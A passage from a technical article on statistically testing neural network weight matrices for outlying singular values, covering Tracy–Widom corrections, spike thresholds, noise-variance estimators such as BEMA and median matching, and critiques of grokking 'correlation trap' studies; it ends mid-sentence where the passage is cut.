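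If the estimate of σ is 1% too low, z rises by about 8, and almost every pure-noise matrix of this size fails the test. If the estimate is 1% too high, the test misses real outliers. In the example with σ = 0.02, the singular value of 2.57 had a z of 3.2 and a p-value of 0.001. With σ = 0.0202, its z falls to −4.8, which would be unusually low for the largest singular value of a noise matrix.

Such errors can arise before training starts. For a 3,072 by 3,072 expert matrix in Trinity Large, using the nominal σ without accounting for the cutoff in the initial distribution would place the edge about nine fluctuation scales too high.

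For pure noise, the researcher can avoid this problem by measuring σ from the entries. The almost 17 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix determine σ to within about 0.02%, and an error of that size moves the edge by only about a seventh of τ. After training, however, the entries also contain the learned part, so the estimate depends on how the researcher separates it from the noise. Nishikawa and colleagues applied the same Tracy–Widom correction with two methods of estimating σ. In the first layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, one method put 226 of the 1,024 singular values above the threshold and the other put 260. For large matrices, estimating σ accurately therefore matters far more than the choice between the 95% and 99% points.

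### The formula in Martin and Mahoney

Martin and Mahoney also give a formula for the edge fluctuation, written for the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N:

‖λ_max − λ⁺‖² = (1/√Q) · (λ⁺)^(2/3) · M^(−2/3).

Here λ⁺ is the upper edge and Q = 1/β. For σ = 1, the right-hand side equals √β(1 + √β)^(4/3) M^(−2/3). This agrees with Johnstone's τ divided by N, except that his τ uses N − 1 in place of N.

However, the left-hand side is a squared difference, so the formula as written makes the tolerance the square root of the right-hand side. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0098 and its square root is 0.099, so the tolerance would be ten times too wide. The square is evidently a mistake, because Martin and Mahoney state just before the formula that the fluctuations scale as M^(−2/3), and with the square they would scale as M^(−1/3).

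The formula also fails for other values of σ. The edge λ⁺ is proportional to σ², so (λ⁺)^(2/3) is proportional to σ^(4/3), while the fluctuation of a squared singular value must be proportional to σ². With σ = 0.02, the right-hand side is almost 14 times too large. Nishikawa and colleagues use the correct scale for any variance,

σ² (1 + √β)^(4/3) β^(−1/6) N^(−2/3),

and *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) gives an equivalent expression for variance one. Nishikawa and colleagues multiply the scale by the 90% point of the Tracy–Widom distribution, so even with the exact σ, about one noise matrix in ten would have a value above their threshold.

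Martin and Mahoney add that M is at least about 400 in the networks they consider, which limits the "maximum deviation" to about 0.02. For σ = 1 and M = 400, the right-hand side of their formula gives 0.046 for a square matrix and 0.016 for one with β = 1/4. At M = 400, it drops to 0.02 only when the long side is about 2.9 times the short side, and a square matrix needs M of about 1,400 to reach the same value. The result is also not a maximum, since about 5% of noise matrices exceed the centring by more than one scale and 1% by more than two.

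### Testing one matrix and testing many

Martin and Mahoney also remark that training produces only one instance of each weight matrix, so "it is not generally possible to apply the TW Law". One matrix is still enough for a hypothesis test, because the theory supplies the distribution under the null model and the researcher compares one observed value with a percentile, as in Johnstone's ten-by-ten example. Their objection does apply to checking whether largest singular values follow the Tracy–Widom curve, which would take a histogram of many draws.

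Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, shuffle the entries of a single trained matrix, fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve and count the eigenvalues above the edge plus the Tracy–Widom scale. If this allowance is one τ, the test has a false-positive rate of about 5%, because the largest eigenvalue falls below μ + τ in about 95% of noise matrices. Shuffling keeps the entries but randomizes their positions, so the test checks whether their values alone produce outliers.

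Testing many matrices produces more false alarms. The language model LLaMA-7B has 224 large weight matrices, with four for attention and three for the feed-forward part in each of its 32 layers. If all of them were pure noise and independent, testing each at the 5% level would give about 11 false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one would be over 99.99%. Anything from 5 to 18 would be unremarkable. Finding outliers in 20 of the 224 would therefore be fairly weak evidence, since chance could account for about half of them.

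The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%, the researcher tests each matrix at 0.05/224, or about 0.0002, and rejects only if z exceeds about 4.0. This reduces sensitivity only slightly. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 0.02, the threshold rises from 2.563 to 2.572, less than 0.4%. The correction is also necessary when a researcher tests the same matrix at many points during training and reports the first rejection. It does not protect against an error in σ, which can affect all 224 tests in the same direction.

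### Second and later singular values

A trained matrix may have several outliers, so after rejecting the null model for the largest singular value, the researcher has to test the second. Once the first value counts as learned, the second is the largest of those that remain, and the researcher should compare it with the largest singular value of a noise matrix. Soshnikov's *A Note on Universality of the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalues* proves that the joint distribution of the top few values under pure noise also has a known limit, but that limit is not the right comparison here because it treats the first value as noise too.

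The reason is easiest to see for a matrix made of Gaussian noise plus an independent learned part of rank r. The learned part acts on only r input directions, so on inputs orthogonal to all of them the matrix acts as pure noise with N rows and M − r columns. For any r input directions, the (r + 1)th largest singular value is at most the largest factor by which the matrix stretches inputs orthogonal to them. Here, that factor is the largest singular value of an N by (M − r) noise matrix. Johnstone proves the corresponding result for a related model, in which a few directions of the data have higher variance.

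This leads to a sequential test. The researcher tests s₁ with the constants for N and M, then s₂ with those for N and M − 1, and so on, stopping at the first value that is not rejected. Counting more than r outliers would require a false rejection at step r + 1, which has a probability of at most about 5%, so no Bonferroni correction is needed within one matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, removing a column lowers the centring by 2σ², or a twentieth of τ, so the researcher can leave the constants unchanged for a few outliers.

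Johnstone applied the method to 162 recordings of a speech sound, each measured at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues were clearly separate. He estimated σ² as 2.09 by dividing the sum of the remaining 158 eigenvalues by 256 × 158. The fourth eigenvalue was 3,447, above the resulting 99% point of 1,768. He rejected equal variances by the same argument for each eigenvalue down to the twelfth. His estimate of σ² included these nine eigenvalues and was therefore probably too high, which makes the rejections more convincing. Johnstone concluded only that the variances were unequal, and did not interpret the nine as separate features of speech.

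Ma notes that geneticists use a similar procedure to decide how many directions of variation in a set of genomes are statistically significant. Weight matrices can depart further from its assumptions. Nishikawa and colleagues count 226 or 260 of 1,024 singular values as signal, which is too many for the learned part to have low rank in any useful sense. They also observe that the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits networks trained on CIFAR-10 less well than those trained on simpler images. A long run of rejections may therefore mean that the noise model is wrong for the whole matrix, and the number of rejections would then not be a count of learned directions.

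### Entry distributions covered by the law

Johnstone's proof assumes Gaussian entries. Soshnikov extended it to other distributions with light tails, but only for nearly square matrices, where N − M is at most of order M^(1/3). *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality* settles the question for independent entries with mean zero and a common distribution when both sides grow in proportion. The Tracy–Widom law holds if and only if

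t⁴ · P(|entry| ≥ t) → 0 as t → ∞,

where the entries have variance one. If the condition fails, the largest singular value can exceed any fixed multiple of the edge with a probability that does not vanish as the matrix grows.

The usual starting weights satisfy the condition because their fourth moments are finite. The condition concerns arbitrarily large entries, so a researcher cannot tell from a finite matrix whether it holds, but can compare the matrix's largest entry with the edge. In a 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix, the largest of the 17 million entries is typically about 5.4σ in absolute value, while the edge is at 128σ.

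Johnstone's constants also require the entries to have equal variance. Fan and Johnstone show that the Tracy–Widom curve can still apply when the rows or columns of a noise matrix have different variances, but with a different edge and scale. Using the equal-variance constants for such a matrix would therefore test it against the wrong edge.

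## How values can leave the bulk without learned directions

A matrix can fail the noise test even if it contains no learned direction. A nonzero mean, unequal variances or a few extreme entries can lift the largest singular value above the edge, sometimes even when the departure from the null model is too small to see in a histogram of the entries.

### The spike threshold

Several departures from the null model amount to adding a rank-one matrix, or spike, to the noise. The strength θ of a spike is its only nonzero singular value. In the limit of large matrices, a spike produces an outlier only if

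θ > σ(NM)^(1/4).

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove this and also give the position of the outlier, which in the notation used here is

s = √((θ² + σ²N)(θ² + σ²M)) / θ.

A weaker spike leaves the largest singular value at the noise edge. Martin and Mahoney state the same condition for weight matrices without the factor σ, so their version holds only for noise of variance one.

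For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the threshold is 64σ, half the edge of 128σ, and the position simplifies to s = θ + 4,096σ²/θ. A spike of strength 100σ therefore produces a singular value of about 141σ. A spike of 67σ, just above the threshold, moves the largest singular value barely past the edge, to about 128.1σ. This is roughly the 95% point of the Tracy–Widom distribution for this size, so a spike has to be about 5% stronger than the threshold before the test is likely to detect it.

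The threshold is lower than the edge because the noise adds to the spike. An input along the spike's direction produces an output of length θ from the spike and another of length about 64σ from the noise. Tilting the input slightly towards directions that the noise amplifies more makes the combined output longer still.

The squared entries of a spike at the threshold add up to 4,096σ², about 0.02% of the noise's total of almost 17 million σ². Such a spike need not come from learning. If the noise is Gaussian, the theorem covers any fixed low-rank matrix, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction.

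### A nonzero mean, one huge entry or one large row

Suppose every entry has mean m instead of zero. The matrix is then noise plus a constant matrix of strength m√(NM), or 4,096m at this size. This strength exceeds 64σ when m exceeds σ/64, so with σ = 0.02, a mean just over 0.0003 is enough to push a singular value out of the bulk. A shift this small is not visible in a histogram, but averaging the entries reveals it, because the average of 17 million noise entries has a standard error of σ/4,096. A researcher can rule out this explanation by subtracting the average entry before computing the singular values.

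A single very large entry is also a spike, with strength equal to its absolute value. It produces an outlier if that value exceeds 64σ, which is 1.28 for σ = 0.02. Gaussian noise almost never produces such an entry.

One row with a larger standard deviation can have the same effect. A row with standard deviation κσ is equivalent to an ordinary noise row plus an independent row of variance (κ² − 1)σ². The extra row is a rank-one addition with squared strength of about 4,096(κ² − 1)σ², which exceeds the required (64σ)² when κ is greater than √2, or about 1.41. A row with twice the usual standard deviation produces a singular value of about 148σ.

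In a rectangular matrix, the required factor depends on the length of the row or column. In a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, a column (4,096 entries) needs 1.22 times the usual standard deviation, while a row (1,024 entries) needs 1.73 times.

The singular vectors help distinguish these cases. According to Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, the squared cosine between the outlier's singular vector and the spike's is 1 − (64σ/θ)² for a square matrix of this size. For the row with twice the usual standard deviation, this is 2/3, so two thirds of the output vector's squared length falls on that row's output unit. A huge entry concentrates both the input and the output vector on single coordinates, whereas a nonzero mean tends to give most components of each vector the same sign. These patterns are only clues to the cause, since a unit may have large weights because of what it has learned.

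### Unequal rows and stacked matrices

A few rows with much larger variance produce about one outlier each. If a substantial share of the rows differ from the rest, these values merge into a wider bulk. There is then no threshold, and any inequality between the rows moves the edge. The formula of Fan and Johnstone gives the new position. If the rows have length L and row i has variance σᵢ², the squared upper edge is the minimum of

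L/x + Σᵢ σᵢ²/(1 − σᵢ²x)

over all x between zero and 1/σ²_max, where σ²_max is the largest row variance. With equal variances, this reduces to the usual σ²(√N + √M)². Transposing the matrix gives the corresponding result for unequal columns.

Small differences in variance between rows can make a pure noise matrix fail the test. Suppose the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix have average variance σ², with 1.1σ² in half the rows and 0.9σ² in the other half. The standard deviations differ from the average by only about 5%, but the squared edge rises by about 160σ², or four times the Tracy–Widom scale. About nine in ten such matrices would fail the test at the 5% level, although every entry is independent noise.

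With variances of 0.5σ² and 1.5σ², the edge moves from 128σ to about 138σ. About 80 of the 4,096 singular values lie above the equal-variance edge. Although the matrix has no learned directions, a researcher who tested these values one after another could report nearly 80.

Stacking several matrices has the same effect. The attention layers of a language model use separate query, key and value weights, but some implementations, including that of GPT-2, store all three as one matrix. Suppose each is a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix, but the value weights have half the standard deviation of the others. If σ² is the average variance of the combined 12,288 by 4,096 matrix, the usual formula puts the edge at about 175σ, while the true edge is about 183σ. About 65 singular values fall between the two. Splitting the stored matrix into its three parts and testing each with its own σ fixes this.

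### Heavy-tailed entries

Entries can also be independent and identically distributed but take extreme values too often. The probability that an entry exceeds t in absolute value falls as 1/tᵃ, where a is the tail exponent. Extreme entries are more common when a is smaller.

In an N by N matrix, the expected number of entries above the spike threshold σ√N is proportional to N^(2 − a/2), where a is the tail exponent. This number grows with N when a is below 4 and shrinks when a is above 4, the same cutoff as in the fourth-moment condition. The table applies this to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have random signs and absolute values that follow an exact power law (a Pareto distribution).

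| Tail exponent | Expected number of entries above 64σ | As the matrix grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | rises as √N |
| 4 | 0.25 | stays constant |
| 5 | 0.004 | falls as 1/√N |

When the tail exponent of the matrix entries is above 4, the largest singular value converges to the usual edge, but convergence can be extremely slow. At an exponent of 4.2, the expected number of entries large enough to push a singular value past the edge falls only as N^(−0.1), so both sides of the matrix would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Martin and Mahoney therefore expect large finite-size deviations in such matrices and warn that these can make the edge indistinguishable from the tail.

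When the tail exponent a is below 4, the largest entries determine the largest singular values, which follow a Fréchet distribution instead of the Tracy–Widom distribution. The Fréchet distribution is the standard law for the maximum of many independent heavy-tailed numbers. The probability that the maximum is at most t is exp(−(t/c)⁻ᵃ), where the scale c grows as (NM)^(1/a), faster than the edge. With an exponent of 3, the largest entry of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is typically about 167σ, and the resulting singular value is about 190σ. In about one such matrix in twelve, the largest entry is more than twice its typical size. A singular value far above the edge is therefore not evidence against noise of this kind.

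For exponents between 2 and 4, Martin and Mahoney describe the whole spectrum as a power law with no bulk edge, even for infinitely large matrices. This conflicts with the Marchenko–Pastur theorem, which requires only finite variance. The power law describes only the stray values above the edge. They note in their table's caption that some of its relations are conjectures. For exponents below 2, the variance is infinite, so there is no σ to put in the edge formula, and the whole spectrum is heavy-tailed.

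A matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without having heavy-tailed entries. Martin and Mahoney found such spectra in many public models and attribute them to strong correlations between entries. They use matrices with heavy-tailed entries only as a mathematical model of these spectra.

### Shuffling the entries

A control separates the effect of the entries' sizes from the effect of their arrangement. The researcher shuffles all entries of the trained matrix, as in Prakash and Martin's test, and recomputes the singular values. Shuffling preserves the entries' mean, variance and extreme values but destroys any pattern across rows and columns.

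A learned spike of strength 256σ, spread evenly over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with equal numbers of positive and negative entries, produces a singular value of 272σ before shuffling. But its individual entries are only about σ/16, and once shuffled into random positions they behave like additional noise. They raise the total variance by 0.4% and the edge by 0.2%, and the outlier disappears.

Shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix mixes entries from large and small rows, so it removes outliers caused by unequal row variances or stacked matrices as well as learned ones. An outlier that disappears may therefore reflect only a few rows with larger weights. A researcher can test for this by shuffling entries only within each row, which preserves the row variances. If the outlier survives this shuffle, a learned pattern across the columns is not needed to explain it.

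An outlier that survives shuffling all the matrix's entries may still come from training. If a learned pattern consists mostly of positive entries, it shifts the mean of the matrix, and shuffling leaves the mean unchanged. Training can also enlarge a few individual weights, and shuffling moves them without changing their size.

Martin and Mahoney used shuffling to check how well the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits a finite matrix with realistic entries. They recommend at least 100 shuffles when estimating the variance, because the result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance.

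### Correlation traps in grokking experiments

Two studies from 2026 treat the outliers that survive shuffling as a warning sign of overfitting. Both concern grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but learns to handle new examples only much later. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training two such networks long after they had learned to handle new examples, and test accuracy fell again while training accuracy remained perfect. They called this phase anti-grokking and the surviving outliers correlation traps. The term "correlation traps" is misleading because shuffling removes the correlations between entries.

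The first network was a three-layer classifier trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, or about two million passes over the data. The second was a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which learned addition modulo 113. At saved checkpoints, Prakash and Martin counted the traps in each matrix:

| Matrix | Traps before grokking | Traps at peak test accuracy | Traps late in training |
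|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 on average |
| Digit classifier, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the digit classifier without weight decay, the traps appeared after about a million steps, around the time test accuracy began to fall. The classifier still labelled about half of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The addition network averaged 68% in the late phase, compared with less than 1% for guessing. The abstract's description of the fall as a return to chance is therefore an exaggeration.

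In their later paper, Prakash and Martin found the same sequence in an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that learned to combine pairs of invented facts. The paper repeats the trap counts for the other two networks, so it does not independently replicate those results.

Extreme weights are a plausible cause of the traps. Late in training, the 200 by 784 first layer of the digit classifier contained an entry of about −14.8. The layer's initial standard deviation was about 0.165, so if the noise level had not changed, the entry's magnitude was about 90σ, well above the spike threshold of about 20σ for a matrix of this shape. In the 200 by 200 second layer, the most extreme entry was about −4.7. Its magnitude was 14.3σ on the same assumption, barely above the threshold of 14.1σ.

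The later paper attributes most traps to several large or moderately large entries acting together. Shuffling can put some of these entries in the same row by chance. For example, two entries of 11σ in one row of the second layer act like a spike of 15.6σ, although neither would produce an outlier alone. The earlier paper also describes the traps as a large shift in the mean entry. Subtracting the mean before shuffling would show how much of the effect comes from this shift.

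The earlier paper proves that an entry larger than the upper edge always produces a surviving outlier. But Prakash and Martin then equate this condition with the spike threshold, which is only half the edge for a square matrix. Their condition would miss the second-layer entry, which is only about half the edge.

It is much less clear whether traps harm a network. In the later paper, Prakash and Martin traced traps back to the unshuffled matrix and replaced them with random vectors. In one case, this made the digit classifier less likely to label images as 5, but for most traps, accuracy fell further or barely changed. They call a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so the label includes traps that the network needs to perform well.

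Training time could also explain the association. The checkpoints with traps are also the most trained, so anything that builds up over millions of steps, such as a few growing weights, would appear alongside the fall in accuracy. The run with weight decay partly supports this explanation, because it developed traps even though its test accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The experiments also differ greatly from ordinary training. The digit classifier started with weights eight times their usual size and was trained on the same 1,000 images about two million times, while large language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times. Prakash and Martin also found traps in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but they describe the trap counts as screening evidence that does not establish harmful behaviour.

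## Estimating the noise variance and testing the estimate on known matrices

The Marchenko–Pastur edge and the Tracy–Widom allowance both depend on σ, which is not known in advance for a trained matrix. Developers often release a model's weights without stating the initial variance, and a published value describes the matrix only before training. During training, weight decay can remove most of the initial noise while the updates add new noise.

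The researcher has to estimate σ, usually from the same spectrum that is being tested. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an error in σ of little more than 0.1% can cancel the Tracy–Widom correction, and outliers can easily cause errors of several percent. Outliers affect each estimator differently.

### Starting variance and total variance

The simplest estimate of the noise variance is its value at initialization, but after training this can be too high or too low. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix starts with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.02, which puts the edge at 2.56. If training shrinks σ to 0.015, the true edge falls to 1.92, and a researcher who still uses 2.56 misses every outlier between the two values. If σ grows to 0.025, the true edge rises to 3.2, and about 430 of the noise singular values (10%) lie above 2.56 and are mistaken for outliers.

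In small image classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent, the initial variance can be a fair approximation of the noise variance after training. Thamm and colleagues fitted the bulk of a 512 by 512 layer before and after training and found similar parameters. Staats and colleagues fitted a trained 3,072 by 1,024 layer and put its upper edge near 2. The Glorot scheme they used implies a starting edge of 1.93, so the noise level had hardly changed. The layer's singular vectors clearly stopped looking random only above a singular value of 2.3. This higher boundary is consistent with the fit, because the singular vectors of an outlier just above the edge still consist mostly of noise.

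A second choice is the total variance, which is the average squared entry of the trained matrix, or the sum of s² divided by NM. This is the best estimate for pure noise, but learned directions add to the sum. If outliers account for a fraction f of the squared norm, the estimate of σ is too high by a factor of 1/√(1 − f). At f = 20%, the estimated edge is 12% too high. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a single singular value sixteen times the edge would account for that fraction. Even f = 1% raises the estimate of σ by 0.5%, which moves the squared edge by about four fluctuation scales.

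When a matrix is noise plus spikes, the total variance always overestimates the noise variance, so a test that uses it can miss outliers but does not produce false ones. Shuffling the entries does not remove this bias, because it leaves the total variance unchanged.

### Removing outliers and refitting

The usual remedy in finance is to take the outliers out of the variance. Martin and Mahoney apply the same correction to weight matrices. It works as follows:

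1. Estimate σ² from the total variance and compute the edge.
2. Set aside every singular value above the edge.
3. Add up the squares of the remaining values and divide by N times their number. This is the new σ².
4. Repeat with the new edge until the set of outliers stops changing.

In the stock-market data of Laloux and colleagues, removing the largest eigenvalue lowers the estimated noise variance from 1 to 0.85. Their best fit is lower, at 0.74, because other eigenvalues above the noise range also contribute to the total variance.

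Re-estimating the noise variance after removing an outlier can reveal smaller ones. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 0.02 might have one outlying singular value of 41 and another of 2.7. Estimating the noise from the total variance puts the edge at 2.86, so only the larger value exceeds it. Removing that value and re-estimating lowers the edge to 2.56, which the second value exceeds.

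The procedure fails if the first round misses every outlier. A few hundred outliers slightly above the true edge can raise the total variance so much that none of them exceeds the estimated edge. The algorithm then stops and reports that the matrix is pure noise.

Suppose the first estimate of σ for a large square noise matrix is 5% too low. About 1.3% of the noise values, or 55 out of 4,096, then lie above the edge. If each round starts again from the full spectrum, the error shrinks to 1.9%, then to 0.5%, and continues towards zero. If the code discards the 55 values permanently, the error stays at 1.9% and the code reports all 55 as outliers.

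### Median matching

The median avoids most of the influence of very large outliers. Under the null model, the median of s² is Nσ² times a constant μ that depends only on β. The estimate is therefore

σ̂² = median(s²) / (Nμ).

*Multidimensional Scaling of Noisy High Dimensional Data* (2018) proves that this ratio converges to the true variance when the number of signal directions stays fixed as the matrix grows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix, the median singular value typically varies by about the distance between two neighbouring singular values, which gives a random error of roughly 0.05% in σ, or 0.4 fluctuation scales. The very large singular value that raised the total-variance estimate by 12% changes this estimate by less than 0.03%, because it counts as one value among 4,096 regardless of its size.

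The number of outliers still affects the estimate of σ. Suppose 5% of a square matrix's singular values are outliers and the rest keep the shape of the noise bulk. The median of the whole spectrum is then the 52.6th percentile of the noise, which is 5.6% higher than the noise median, so the estimated σ and edge are both 5.6% too high. In a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix the bulk is narrower, and the same share of outliers raises the estimate of σ by only 2.2%. The convergence proof does not rule out this error because it covers a fixed number of signals, whose share of the spectrum vanishes as the matrix grows.

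*Iterative detection of global factors near the BBP phase transition* (2026) describes a procedure for correlation matrices that tests the eigenvalues one at a time, starting with the largest. Before each test, it re-estimates the noise variance by dividing the median of the remaining eigenvalues by the Marchenko–Pastur median for the reduced aspect ratio. The edge therefore falls as the procedure removes strong factors, which makes weak ones easier to find.

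### Fitting the bulk

Median matching uses a single point of the spectrum. Other methods fit a range of the spectrum, which reduces random error and shows whether the bulk has the Marchenko–Pastur shape.

Thamm and colleagues modify the Marchenko–Pastur curve by setting its lower edge to the smallest observed singular value and fitting the upper edge and σ² separately. In the ordinary law, σ and the shape of the matrix determine both edges, so this version has an additional free parameter. They interpret this parameter as an estimate of the share of the spectrum that still follows the law.

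For example, in the square case the lower edge is zero and the area under their curve is s_max²/(4Nσ²), where s_max is the fitted upper edge. The area is one if s_max equals the usual 2σ√N. If the fitted edge is 5% lower, the area is 0.90, so the curve accounts for 90% of the singular values. The fit can therefore exclude outliers from the curve without distorting σ.

With this freedom, however, the fitted edge no longer follows from σ, N and M, so the Tracy–Widom constants do not apply to it. If training stretches the bulk, the fit can extend the curve to cover the stretched part, whereas a strict test would reject the null model. In a rectangular matrix, the lower edge also depends on one value, so a single suppressed direction can lower it a lot.

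Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) keeps the ordinary law and fits only σ². Ke, Ma and Lin (2020), in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, developed it for statistical data. For a weight matrix, the steps are:

1. Sort the squared singular values and discard the top and bottom 20%.
2. For each remaining s², compute the Marchenko–Pastur value q that has the same rank when Nσ² = 1.
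3. Plot s² against q and fit a straight line through the origin by least squares. Its slope, Σ q s² / Σ q², is the estimate of Nσ².
4. Compute the squared edge from this estimate and add the 90% point of the Tracy–Widom distribution, 0.45, times the fluctuation scale.
5. Count the squared singular values above this threshold.

In a simulated example, Ke and colleagues drew 1,000 observations of 500 variables, ten with variance 5.4 and the rest with variance 2. BEMA estimated the noise variance at 2.04 and found exactly ten spikes. The estimate is 2% too high, which for a matrix of this size raises the estimated noise edge by about 2.5 fluctuation scales. The ten spikes were strong enough to stay well above the threshold, but a weak spike could have been missed.

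Ke and colleagues describe median matching as fitting the same line through one point, and argue that using many points makes the estimate more robust. Using many points reduces random error but does not correct for outliers, which shift the rank of every noise value in the same direction. For a square matrix with 5% outliers, applying the BEMA formula to the quarter-circle law gives a σ about 6% too high, a slightly larger error than median matching gives.

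The plot in step 3 also shows whether the Marchenko–Pastur law fits. If the points curve away from a line through the origin, no value of σ makes it fit, and the researcher should not trust the edge. One possible cause is unequal variances between rows or columns. For this case, Ke and colleagues provide a second version of BEMA, which assumes the variances follow a gamma distribution and estimates their mean and spread. It then simulates 500 noise matrices using these estimates and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of their largest eigenvalues.

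A test of this version used 1,000 observations of 200 variables whose noise variances had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, with five spikes added. The points for the ordinary version did not follow a line through the origin. This version estimated the mean variance at 1.02 and found all five spikes. It deserves more use on weight matrices than the ordinary version because even small differences in row variance can make a noise matrix fail the standard test.

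Gaussian broadening fits the density of the singular values instead of their ranks. It replaces each singular value with a Gaussian curve and averages the curves into a smooth density. Each curve's width is half the distance between the singular values *a* places above and below it in sorted order, often with *a* = 15. The researcher then chooses the σ that minimizes the squared difference between this density and the Marchenko–Pastur density, summed over all the singular values.

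This smoothing is coarse near the edge, where singular values are sparse. In a 512 by 512 noise matrix, the top 30 values cover about 13% of the distance from zero to the edge, so the Gaussian curves there have a width of nearly 7% of that distance, while the edge fluctuates by only about 0.5%. The method can therefore estimate σ from the overall shape of the bulk but cannot locate the edge directly. Outliers also bias the estimate upward. With 5% outliers, the observed bulk has an area of 0.95, but the fitted curve always has an area of one. A larger σ lowers and widens the curve, bringing it closer to the observed height.

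### BEMA and Gaussian broadening compared

Nishikawa and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of image classifier: a fully connected network and modified versions of the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet. They trained each on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Both methods used the same Tracy–Widom term, so the counts differ only because of σ.

| Layer | Singular values | MNIST: BEMA / broadening | CIFAR-10: BEMA / broadening |
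|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, second layer | 512 | 20 / 17 | 95 / 112 |
| LeNet, first fully connected layer | 500 | 53 / 53 | 138 / 117 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 576 | 42 / 39 | 85 / 89 |

Neither method consistently finds more outliers. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian broadening finds 17 more than BEMA in the fully connected network and 21 fewer in LeNet. The methods disagree most where the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits worst and outliers make up a fifth or more of the spectrum. Such spectra don't fit the assumption of a few outliers above a clean bulk, so an estimator that relies on it has no correct value to recover.

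After Nishikawa and colleagues deleted all singular values below the threshold in every layer of their LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, the network classified 76.3% of the test images correctly with either method of estimating σ. This is reassuring for compression, where keeping or deleting a few extra singular values hardly matters, but it also means that accuracy can't be used to tell which σ is right.

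Nishikawa and colleagues propose a score for choosing between thresholds. It estimates how closely the singular vectors above the threshold match those of the underlying signal, and gives more weight to singular values far above it. In the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network, BEMA scored 0.920 and Gaussian broadening 0.929. But the score uses each method's own σ̂ to estimate the match. If σ̂ is too low, the outliers look stronger relative to the noise and their vectors more accurate, so a higher score is weak evidence that σ̂ is more accurate.

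Measuring σ independently of the spectrum would settle the matter, and this is possible for optimizer updates. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) estimates the noise in a gradient by splitting a batch of training examples in two and subtracting one half's gradient from the other's. Both halves have the same expected gradient, so it cancels and leaves only noise. If the halves are equal in size, half of the difference has the same noise variance as the full-batch gradient. This method can't be applied to a finished weight matrix because there is no second copy with the same signal and independent noise. Retraining the network from another random start would not provide one, because the second network would generally learn different directions as well as different noise.

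### A bootstrap interval for the edge

Another approach is to estimate the edge directly, without estimating σ. *Bias-Corrected Multiplier Bootstrap Inference for Spectral Edges of Large Covariance Matrices* (Ding, Hu and Xie, 2026) does this for data whose variables may have unequal variances. The edge and the Tracy–Widom scale then depend on all the variances, which are hard to estimate, so the method perturbs the data many times and measures how much a singular value near the edge moves.

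Applied to a weight matrix whose N rows play the part of observations, it takes four steps:

1. Multiply the squared length of every row by its own random factor with mean one. The factors follow a rescaled chi-squared distribution, whose spread the researcher calibrates beforehand on Gaussian matrices of the same shape.
2. Repeat this B + 1 times, where B is large (2,000 in the simulations). Each time, record the eigenvalue of WᵀW/N at a fixed rank r₀, low enough in the order to lie below all the outliers. Ding and colleagues suggest r₀ = 3 ln N, rounded down.
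3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the first B results. The random factors shift the edge, so subtract this mean from the eigenvalue of rank r₀ in the original matrix to obtain a correction.
4. Add the correction to the last of the B + 1 results. The 95% interval for the edge extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of this number.

Eigenvalues above the upper end of the interval count as outliers. The researcher uses the random factors to make the edge fluctuate more than it naturally would. These larger fluctuations are approximately Gaussian, and the researcher can estimate their size from the repeated draws without Tracy–Widom constants.

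In simulations with Gaussian data, including data with unequal variances, nominal 95% intervals contained the true edge 93.3% to 96.0% of the time. Ding and colleagues also analysed two genetic data sets with samples from five populations, which should produce four outliers. Their method found four in both data sets, while BEMA found four in the first and three in the second.

Because of the added fluctuation, a spike must exceed the detection threshold by a margin that shrinks only as N^(−1/6), compared with N^(−1/3) for methods that use the natural fluctuation. At N = 4,096, these factors are 0.25 and 0.063.

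The more serious obstacle for weight matrices is that the method assumes the eigenvalue of rank r₀ is still part of the bulk. For the 1,024 by 512 layer that Nishikawa and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the suggested rank is 20. If that layer has about 100 outliers, the twentieth eigenvalue is one of them, and the interval surrounds an outlier instead of the edge. A researcher could choose a larger r₀, but the theory covers only a fixed number of spikes, and an eigenvalue deep in the bulk lies well below the edge. The method also requires thousands of decompositions of a large matrix. It is best suited to matrices with few outliers and clearly unequal rows.

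### A median formula that turns noise into outliers

A wrong constant in the estimator can do more damage than any of these biases. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, counted outliers in eleven released language models. They examined the four weight matrices of each attention layer: query, key, value and output. They estimated the noise variance as

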